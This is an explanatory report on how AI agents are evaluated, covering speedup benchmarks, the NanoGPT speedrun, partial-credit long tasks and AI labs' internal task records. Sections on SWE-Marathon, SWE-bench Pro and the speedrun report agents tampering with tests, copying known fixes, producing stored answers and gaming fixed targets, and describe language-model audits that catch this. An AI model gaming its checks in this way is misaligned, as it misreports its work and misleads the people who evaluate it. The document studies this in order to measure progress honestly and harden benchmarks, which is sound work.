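A task can still distinguish between two models that both pass every test if it is scored on a quantity that can keep falling, such as processor use, a program's running time or the time it takes to train a model. When Anthropic moved its API to Rust, for example, the new version had to give the same answers as the old one while using less processing power. Each answer either matches or doesn't, but processor use can keep falling after they all match.

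The task still needs a pass-or-fail check for correctness, because a program that does nothing would otherwise score very well. The score is normally the running time of the fastest version that gives correct results. This score provides more information per attempt than a pass mark. If the pass mark is a 50% cut in running time, an agent that achieves a 5% cut and one that achieves 45% both fail.

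### Comparing speedups

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds. A 2x speedup reduces that to 50 seconds and a 4x speedup to 25, so going from 2x to 4x halves the running time. At 50x the program takes 2 seconds and at 52x about 1.92, a cut of just under 4%. Both steps add two to the speedup, but halving the running time from 50x would require reaching 100x. That would take about 18 successive cuts of just under 4%.

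Speedups also depend on the starting program, or baseline. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results from KernelBench-Mega, a benchmark of writing fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Claude Fable's program was 18.71 times as fast as the baseline, against 14.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, 11.14 for GLM-5.2 and 4.34 for GPT-5.5. A baseline half as fast would have doubled all four speedups, but Fable's program would still have been 30% faster than Opus 4.8's, and the other ratios between models would also have stayed the same. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the two Claude models.

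### From RE-Bench to November 2026

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts on machine-learning research. Its seven tasks were to:

- make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster
- write a fast GPU program for a mathematical function
- repair a language model with a scrambled input layer
- use small experiments to choose the best settings for a larger training run
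- build a language model without using division or exponentials
- train GPT-2 to answer questions by reinforcement learning
- write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust

METR set the starting code's score at 0 and a strong reference solution's at 1, and a better solution could score above 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were split across several attempts and only the best counted, so the result doesn't measure how well anyone would do with 32 hours for a single attempt.

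METR has since proposed an "apple-picking" model that would explain this pattern. In this model, an agent quickly picks the low apples (the kinds of improvement it knows how to find) but can't reach the higher ones. Running it again on the improved program gains little because the low apples are already gone. A person works more slowly but can find improvements that the agent can't.

Two years later, in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled individuals METR tested on its optimisation tasks.

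People also get further in a given time when they work with a better model. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Comparing the time needed for the same result avoids having to decide how much more a 4x speedup of the script is worth than a 2x one. But this was one task, and a different one could give a very different ratio.

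### Who set the NanoGPT records

Beating one tester is easier than improving on everything that people have found in two years. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows the harder comparison. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs, and the fastest to reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text holds the record. (The target is a loss of 3.28, where lower is better.)

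In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken from elsewhere multiplied the speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0 and inventions by 1.6.

The official history credits an AI agent with only four of the 77 records, each time alongside a human. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but thought they looked much like a random sample of recent human ones. It didn't know how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed.

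In July, METR (2026) tested what agents could do alone. It started six models from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. METR chose a recent record because, in earlier runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 had written that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and had named some that people made after that record. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

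Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1%. At that rate, Opus 4.8 and a person would achieve the same gain on a budget of about $3,300, which METR calls the model's expenditure horizon. With a larger budget, the person would do better. GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon was $2,300. Both are far below the $250,000 of labour that METR thinks people had put into the speedrun.

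Stronger models existed even then. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Other projects have also gone further. Wang (2026) reports that the company Recursive, in its work on using AI to improve AI, cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June, a gain of 3%. At METR's rate, that would take a person about 47 hours.

Agents have also set records on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters) and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning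 Benchmark* (2025), agents only had to reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made, and the models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

Agents have gone from failing to reproduce human records to setting a few of their own. Their known contributions are still a small part of the 31-fold speedup, but a fair comparison would allow for how late they joined. Before record 19, each 1% improvement cost people only about $200, because they could import techniques others had already developed. By the time agents joined, the same improvement cost over ten times as much.

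### When the curve flattens

A graph of an agent's best score against time or money usually rises quickly and then flattens, but the choice of axis can cause the flattening. If every doubling of spending makes a program 0.3% faster, going from $5,000 to $10,000 gains the same as going from $500 to $1,000. The curve flattens on a linear axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. In the July runs, METR found roughly this pattern for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early on either axis.

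A curve that is flat even on a logarithmic axis may mean that the model can't come up with further improvements, that the task has little left to gain, or that the agent is searching badly. Finding a better solution rules out the second explanation. For example, newer models improved the same code on which GPT-5 had stalled, so GPT-5 can't have reached the fastest possible training time.

For some programs, engineers can calculate a physical limit on speed. If a program has to read 20 gigabytes from memory that supplies 2,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 10 milliseconds. Once an agent's version takes 11 milliseconds, no model can make it more than 10% faster on that hardware, so a flat curve from then on isn't evidence that the model is weak.

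Nobody can do the same calculation for the speedrun. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that almost all of the speedrun's gains came from training the model with less computation, and hardly any from running the same computation faster. Chip speed limits only the second kind of gain, and the minimum computation needed to train the model is unknown.

A plateau in the contest's record can be misleading. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contributors had applied many optimisations. One reader concluded that the contest was saturated. The record then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, and by March 2026 it was less than half its level during the plateau.

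Restarting the agent several times helps show whether a low score comes from a weak model or a poor search. If the attempts end with very different scores, luck matters and more attempts should help. If they all end with similar scores, the model is probably the limit. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an example from a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Every run of two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, settled on shortening the training from 10.5 passes over the images to between 9 and 9.75. Bad luck doesn't explain this, because it happened in every run, and neither does the task, because Fable found other kinds of improvement.

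The scaffold can also limit a model's performance. METR's agents often declared themselves finished after little effort, so METR used its scaffold to push them to continue. They still spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. METR expected a better scaffold to achieve the same gains on a smaller budget but thought it unlikely to raise the maximum.

Scores taken partway through a long attempt can understate what the same person or agent would achieve with a shorter deadline. For example, someone who expects to work for a week may spend the first day reading, and would score poorly if measured that evening.

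### Noise and overfitting

The running time of the same training code varies slightly between runs and machines. METR describes a contributor who tried to reproduce a record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. That 0.7% difference is about half of Opus 4.8's total gain. The contributor's improved version then took 86.22 seconds on the same hardware, which was still slower than the official record. The contest subtracts the difference between two runs on the same hardware, 0.52 seconds in this case, from the old record, so the new record became 85.58 seconds.

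An agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest also selects for lucky measurement errors. If it tests 100 variants that are all exactly as fast as the original, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best will appear about 1.25% faster on average. Averaging eight timings of each variant reduces this false gain to about 0.44%. Timing the winner again and using only the new measurements removes the bias, because they weren't used to choose it.

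METR therefore ran every promising solution at least 40 more times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their final versions turned out to be no faster than the original. This wasn't visible in the graph of the best score so far, because that graph can never go down.

A stricter standard of proof can shift scores almost as much as an agent's work does. On the step-counting track, the leaderboard had accepted a baseline of 3,250 steps, but the same code needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own checks. GPT-5.5 reduced this to 3,234, a gain of 56 steps by the stricter standard. The gain would appear to be only 16 steps if measured against the leaderboard's figure.

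Repeated timing can't detect overfitting, in which a change works only under the exact conditions of the test. The speedrun always checks the model's loss on the same sample of text against the same target. Opus 4.8 gained about 0.55% by training past the planned end and stopping at the first check that reached the target. GPT-5.5 gained 0.5% by freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both changes save time in the contest, but the speedrun's maintainer would reject them as too brittle. METR regards such tricks as a special case of reward hacking.

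The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Testing the changes with a different target, a fresh sample of text or a larger model would show which gains carry over. That takes more compute than another timing run, especially if the larger model is close to the size that laboratories train.

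### Choosing the people

Whether agents match people depends on which people they are compared with and how long those people had. METR's testers for its time-horizon tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project, which would put them at a disadvantage on a problem like the speedrun. One prolific speedrun contributor spent about 70 hours on their first record, far longer than an eight-hour test would allow, and most of that time went on learning how the code and the contest worked. A later record took them ten minutes, though they called that unrepresentative.

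Help from AI also makes the comparison less clear. RE-Bench's experts could use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out, so the human scores already reflect some AI assistance. If METR repeated the test today under the same rule, the human scores would probably rise because the assistants have improved. Forbidding assistants would give a more stable reference, but it would be less like how researchers now work.

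Even the cost of past human work is hard to establish. METR asked two contributors about six records, which had taken them 24 hours each on average, or about 14 hours for every 1%. That left out about 500 hours that one of them had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, it adds 28 hours to each and would more than double the average. METR also tried other assumptions about the cost of human progress:

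| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures vary more than fiftyfold, and the two models rank in the opposite order in the top row. The speedups are steadier at the higher costs. Dividing Opus 4.8's horizon by the cost of 1% gives a gain of 1.3% in the middle row and 1.4% in the bottom row, because the agent's curve is nearly flat by then. The size of the gain is therefore more dependable than the horizon.

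A human reference can also stop working, even on a task with no top score. If agents do better than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. In a review of such measures, METR (2026) points out that researchers can still compare what people and agents spend to reach the same score. If a person needs $2,500 for a 1% gain and an agent needs $250, the agent costs a tenth as much as the person, and a later agent that needs $25 costs a hundredth as much.

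## SWE-Marathon and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: partial credit and cheating on the checks

Most long projects, unlike optimisation tasks, are scored only as pass or fail, so an agent that works for hours and fails one check gets the same zero as one that gives up after five minutes. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (July 2026) splits each task into parts and gives credit for each. SWE-Marathon (June 2026) counts only complete successes, and its designers put much of their effort into stopping agents from cheating on the checks.

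### Twenty large projects

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve rebuilding or porting existing software, such as translating Kubernetes, a server management system, from Go to Rust. Five require building a working copy of a product like Slack or Excel, five are machine-learning projects and two are optimisation problems. Agents get two to ten hours, depending on the task, and aren't told the limit.

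Most tasks have visible tests for the agent to use while it works and stricter hidden tests for the final score. Tests can't easily check whether a person could use a chat program, so for some of the product copies, a second AI agent opens the finished program in a browser and tries to use it. The score is the lower of the two results, so a program has to pass both. One chat program passed its server tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window.

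Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts per task, for a total of 1,300 attempts. An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the median was 7.6 million because a few attempts used far more, up to 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest came from the scaffold resending the record of earlier work to the model at every step, so total tokens are a poor measure of how much work an agent did. GPT-5.5's median was 0.4 million tokens with one scaffold and 4.8 million with another.

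Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Desai (2026), in a talk also called *SWE-Marathon*, gave the best rate as 26%, and the public leaderboard has changed since then. The strongest models in the published results were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so they reflect mid-2026 and are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do.

### Credit for each part

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use 46 tasks, including games, scientific computing and the repair of deliberately broken data-processing programs. A program scores each of a task's *K* parts from 0 to 1. If part *k* has score *r*ₖ and weight *w*ₖ, the task's score is the weighted average

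*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*_K*r*_K) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*_K)

The parts of a task have equal weight by default, though the final goal sometimes counts for more. On a task with five equal parts, an agent that completes three, gets halfway through the fourth and fails the fifth scores 0.7. Li and colleagues count a task as passed at 0.95 or above.

In results dated October, 17 models attempted each task once, with 90 minutes per attempt. Grok 4.5 passed 13 tasks (28.3%) but got full marks on only nine (19.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each. The test included no Claude models. Li and colleagues had adjusted the tasks until DeepSeek V4 Pro found them hard within 90 minutes, so low scores were partly by design.

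Of the 782 attempts, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491, or 62.8%, made some progress that a pass rate would not show. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and came close to passing five, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. Across all models, 90 attempts scored between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice the number that passed.

Partial scores also help explain the failures. In 79% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, the agent was still working when time ran out. These runs had average scores of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so most were probably far from finished. In 14 other runs, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75. Seven different models stopped work on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left, treating it as finished, so more time would not have helped them.

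As with MirrorCode, partial scores can rise well before the pass rate does. Suppose a task has 20 equally weighted checks, and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability:

| Average partial score | Chance of passing all 20 checks |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the pass rate, while going from 95% to 99% adds 46.

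### When the last part is the hardest

The parts of a real task are rarely equally hard, so partial credit can overstate progress. Suppose a 40-hour project has ten equally weighted parts, nine that take a person one hour each and one that takes 31. An agent that finishes the nine short parts scores 0.9 after doing less than a quarter of the work. If one model completes five of the short parts and its successor completes all nine, the work completed rises from 5 human hours to 9, while the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The next model may then seem likely to finish the project, even though the remaining part would take a person 31 hours.

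Weighting each part by its human time would correct this example, but it requires good estimates of how long every part takes. Li and colleagues instead reduce the problem by giving little weight to simple public checks and most of the weight to harder hidden ones. But some of their 90 near-misses may still be much further from success than their scores suggest. Running later models on the same tasks would show how many of these become passes.

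An agent can also score high on average and still have a serious fault. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun et al., 2026) tested whether agents broke existing features while adding new ones. Every model averaged above 98% on these tests, but agents left all existing features intact in only 70% to 88% of tasks. The second figure is more informative for someone who has to use the software.

Feng and colleagues found that agents stalled before 30% completion on most tasks, whereas near-misses were common in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. They tested older models, which could explain the difference, but so could the way each team divided its tasks into parts. The same agents will fail later on tasks that open with several easy parts than on tasks that start with the hardest part. Partial scores are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks. This matters for Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, whose headline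 result is an average partial score on 34 long tasks.

### What short tasks predict

Because errors accumulate, an agent can fail most long tasks even if it handles each step as reliably as it would in a short task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this effect from difficulties that arise only in long tasks.

They divide a long task into stages that a program can check. The same agent, with the same tools, then attempts each stage separately, starting from a state in which the earlier stages are already complete. If it succeeds at stage *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, its expected success rate on the whole task is

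*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The agent also attempts the whole task, which gives an observed success rate. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected rate to the observed rate. In Peng and colleagues' example, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, the residual is 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its short-task skill. A residual of zero would mean that short-task skill explained the whole result. The residual can also be negative, for example if the agent goes back and repairs earlier mistakes.

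Peng and colleagues did not measure a residual, and found no earlier study that had carried out the full procedure. The closest evidence they cite comes from *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. The average success rate per bug was 58.9% when each bug started from correct code and 36.5% when agents had to build on their own earlier changes.

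The failure rate therefore rose from 41.1% to 63.5%. By this measure, about 65% of the failures would have happened on separate short tasks anyway, and about 35% came from building on earlier work. Peng and colleagues also report that 318 of 663 later failures, or 48%, were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code. That figure probably overstates the effect, because an agent with an even chance of fixing a bug will often succeed once and fail once by luck.

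The gap may be larger for bigger pieces of work. On SWE-Milestone, which Peng and colleagues also discuss, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a project's development, but at best 38% when they had to continue from their own code. Neither comparison gives a residual, because nobody multiplied the stage results together to predict success on whole projects.

The same information is missing for newer results. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) describes 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that would take several hours apiece and build on the agent's own code. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. An agent that got each step right 84% of the time would finish a ten-step chain about as often as the best model solved these tasks. If the best model gets more than 84% of separate steps right, something about long work is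 holding it back; otherwise, ordinary accumulation of errors explains its low score.

Measuring the residual accurately is expensive. Even with 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, the 95% interval for the fourfold gap in Peng and colleagues' example would still run from about 1.7 to 10, and a single SWE-Marathon attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. The attempts must also have comparable budgets, because an agent that gets a new budget for every stage may do better just by using more in total.

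Even a reliable residual would not identify the cause. In SWE-Marathon, one scaffold had to summarise its earlier work in 71 attempts. None of these passed, compared with 8.9% of its other attempts. The summaries may have lost something important, or agents may have needed them mostly in attempts that were already going badly. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the same tasks with and without summaries, keeping everything else unchanged.

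### Attempts to cheat

Agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon attempts. To measure this, Desai and colleagues had a language model read the full record, submitted files and test results of each attempt and give the attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken at least one step toward cheating. In 132 attempts (10.2%), the score was 0.85 or more, which meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the checks.

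The agents interfered with tests or tools, used existing programs they were forbidden to use, or produced stored answers instead of doing the work. Each task's own checks had already given all 132 submissions a score of zero, so the published pass rates needed no later correction. If all these submissions had passed, the average pass rate would have been ten points higher and GPT-5.5's would have been 26 points higher, on a benchmark where no agent reached 30%.

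These rates are lower bounds because the language model could catch only cheating that left evidence. A successful cheat that left none would count as an honest pass. The zero also does not correct for cheating in partial scores. Desai and colleagues warn that a caught submission can still get a high partial score by passing, or gaming, the other tests.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. But a low rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a Cursor study by Jain, reports that Opus 4.8 copied the known fix, usually from the web, in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. The model had far more to copy on that benchmark because its fixes are published.

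### When passes rise and honest success falls

Suppose a model passes 26 of 100 tasks and its successor passes 30, but an audit finds that 6 of the first model's passes and 14 of the second's came from cheating. The reported score rose by four points, but the number of tasks passed without cheating fell from 20 to 16. If both models had cheated on six tasks, that number would have risen by four, the same as the reported gain.

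An imperfect audit removes only part of the error. If this audit had caught half of the cheated passes, it would have left each model with 23 passes, and progress would have seemed to stop.

Subtracting cheated passes also doesn't show what a model could have done honestly, because an agent may copy an answer it could have worked out. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in Jain's tests. Removing the 63% of passes that used a known fix would leave about 32%, but the model scored 73% when Jain blocked access to the fixes and ran the benchmark again. In the hypothetical, the first model's honest score could likewise be from 20 to 26, and the second model's from 16 to 30. Only a new run with the loophole closed would show whether the second model was better.

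Jain ran this kind of comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual. Under the usual conditions, Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2%, a gain of almost 15 points. With the fixes blocked, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of about six points. About 60% of the apparent progress disappeared, but a real improvement remained. The stricter conditions may also have blocked some legitimate use of the web, so the true gain could be somewhat larger. Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding models, though the score of its own Composer 2.5 fell even more than Opus 4.8's on SWE-bench Pro.

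### Why stronger models can make the error larger

Finding a weakness in a test takes much the same skill as finding a bug, so models that get better at debugging will often get better at cheating too. Larger budgets also give them more time to look for weaknesses. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking access to the fixes lowered Opus 4.8's score by 4.0 points at its medium effort setting and by 9.1 at its highest. Longer tasks make cheating more attractive because they require more honest work but may not require a longer shortcut. In SWE-Marathon, cheating attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same tasks.

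Training on checkable rewards can reinforce cheating, since a cheat that passes the check earns the same reward as real work. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning. The developers became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, and they traced the rise to answers left in the projects' stored history.

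Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. On 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both models had passed, they confirmed cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 on 24% and by Claude Fable 5 on 73%. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next models reversed the trend:

| Model | Tasks passed | With confirmed cheating | Without confirmed cheating |
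|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

This is the opposite of the hypothetical. Both newer models passed fewer of these tasks, but many more of their passes appear to be honest, so the raw totals would make real progress look like a decline. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the change to better behaviour by the models, because access to the web and project history differed between runs. Fable 5.1 also could not have passed more of the 49 tasks than Fable 5, which had passed them all. Still, the table shows that cheating can make progress look too slow as well as too fast.

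### Closing the loopholes

The right safeguard depends on how agents cheat. Held-out tests like MirrorCode's catch a program that only stores the answers to visible tests, but a copied solution that works will pass them. Most of the cheating Jain found used the web, so blocking web access helped a lot. In SWE-Marathon, every attempt to cheat happened inside the agent's working environment, so cutting off the internet would not have stopped any of them.

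Before release, Desai and colleagues therefore told agents to pass the tasks without doing the intended work, and fixed 12 exploits found this way. They also added checks to each task that set the score to zero if they detect tampering. Nobody can anticipate every trick, so audits of the finished attempts are still necessary. Terminal-Bench, an older benchmark of command-line tasks, now requires the full record of every passing attempt on its leaderboard and gives zero to any that cheated.

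Repairing a task takes more than blocking the method an agent used to cheat. Luo and colleagues closed one route to a hidden answer and confirmed that the recorded cheat no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts, an agent found the same information elsewhere. After they removed that copy too, none of the new attempts reached the hidden information. They recommend repeating the old cheat and running fresh attempts, which also show whether an agent can still solve the task honestly. They took only three tasks through the whole process, so it is unclear how well it would work on a full benchmark.

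Older models also need to be tested on the repaired tasks. In the hypothetical, removing the cheated passes from only the newer model's score would compare 26 with 16, making a four-point fall in honest successes look like a ten-point fall.

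## Work that no test can score: judgement tasks and the laboratories' own records

Much of people's work cannot be checked automatically. No program can decide whether a research question was worth asking, and even experts may not know until years later. This makes it harder for developers to train models on such work with reinforcement learning. Models could in principle get much better at porting parsers without getting any better at choosing what to research. The evidence on whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement comes from experts who grade judgement tasks and from AI companies' records of the tasks their own researchers give to agents.

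### Worse, or improving more slowly?

A model can be worse at one kind of work than at another and still be improving at both equally fast. Suppose the best models have a 32-hour horizon on checkable tasks and a one-hour horizon on other work. If both horizons double every four months, models will reach 32 hours on the other work in 20 months. If the horizon on other work doubles only every eight months, they will take 40 months, and by then the gap will have grown from 32-fold to 1,024-fold. Today's gap is the same in both cases, so measuring it once can't show whether it will grow.

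METR's 2025 comparison of fields fits the first case, because the fields differ widely in level but grow at similar rates. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the 40- to 100-fold gap for operating a computer by sight equals 19 to 24 months of progress. A program can easily check whether an agent filled in a web form correctly, so a gap this large can have causes other than a lack of automatic checks.

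### METR's judgement tasks

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues included judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research. One was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Yet according to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

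Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough to use. But Newsroom America doesn't define that standard or give the number of designs. The number matters because if METR had scored 20 designs and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%.

The ratings are better evidence of change than the count of useful designs, which could stay at zero while the designs improved a lot. They suggest that models improved over the year but don't show how fast, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no unit to compare with a doubling of the time horizon.

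In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark that METR (2026) had already used in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. Todd (2026) explains in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that Redwood Research built it from more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. The benchmark compares models' scores for each argument with experts' scores. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and if the trend continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

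Once the experts have given their scores, however, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs. Developers could therefore train models on expert scores much as they train them on the answers to mathematics problems. The comparison can't show that a model judges better than the experts, because any disagreement counts against the model. Recognising a good argument may also be easier than thinking of one.

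A third test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), concerns the choice of what to research. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident in their preference, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, while the estimated agreement for human researchers was 77%.

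Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, so the model may have been barely better than chance. The same model had scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, so great skill at repairing software doesn't guarantee good judgement about research. But we can't tell from one model's score whether models are improving.

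### What happens to delegated research tasks

Company records cover tasks that employees actually wanted done, while benchmarks are limited to tasks that their designers can score. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

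Over six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If agents had completed 60% of the tasks in that group, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take a person, as with METR's time horizon, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as the time agents took.

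OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without any intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so the new figures don't continue the trend in its September report. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated.

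Such a change could explain the whole rise. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks make up 26% of the work, the overall success rate is 23%. If their share grows to 72%, the overall rate rises to 46%, even if the agents haven't improved. But the work may have shifted toward difficult tasks instead. In September, OpenAI observed that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would have hidden some of the agents' improvement.

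The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed on 46 of 100 tasks with known outcomes, and another 50 have unknown outcomes, the success rate across all 150 could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The missing tasks probably include many that are hard to check, so the records are better evidence about ordinary research work than about work whose success is hardest to recognise.

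Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of the remaining 75% may have succeeded with human help, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counts them all as failures.

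If success depended only on how easily a task can be checked, we would expect a different order. A test can compare the outputs and speed of two versions of the code that runs a model, but deciding whether an odd result in a training run is worth investigating takes some judgement. The two kinds of task probably also differed in length and difficulty.

OpenAI's researchers still make most of the high-level decisions. In August, planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This may mean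 that agents are improving at work that is hard to check, though a few recollections about two models can't establish a trend.

Other companies' records are harder to compare. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, states in its section headings that AI research as a whole did not accelerate significantly and that people remained involved even as some parts became automated. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The 26% figure measures how work was divided between people and AI, and gives no success rate.

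### How large is the gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the laboratories' own records contradict both METR's trend and the forecasts that extend it. He compared models' 80% horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, on benchmarks and in company records. For models of matching ability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The horizon in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

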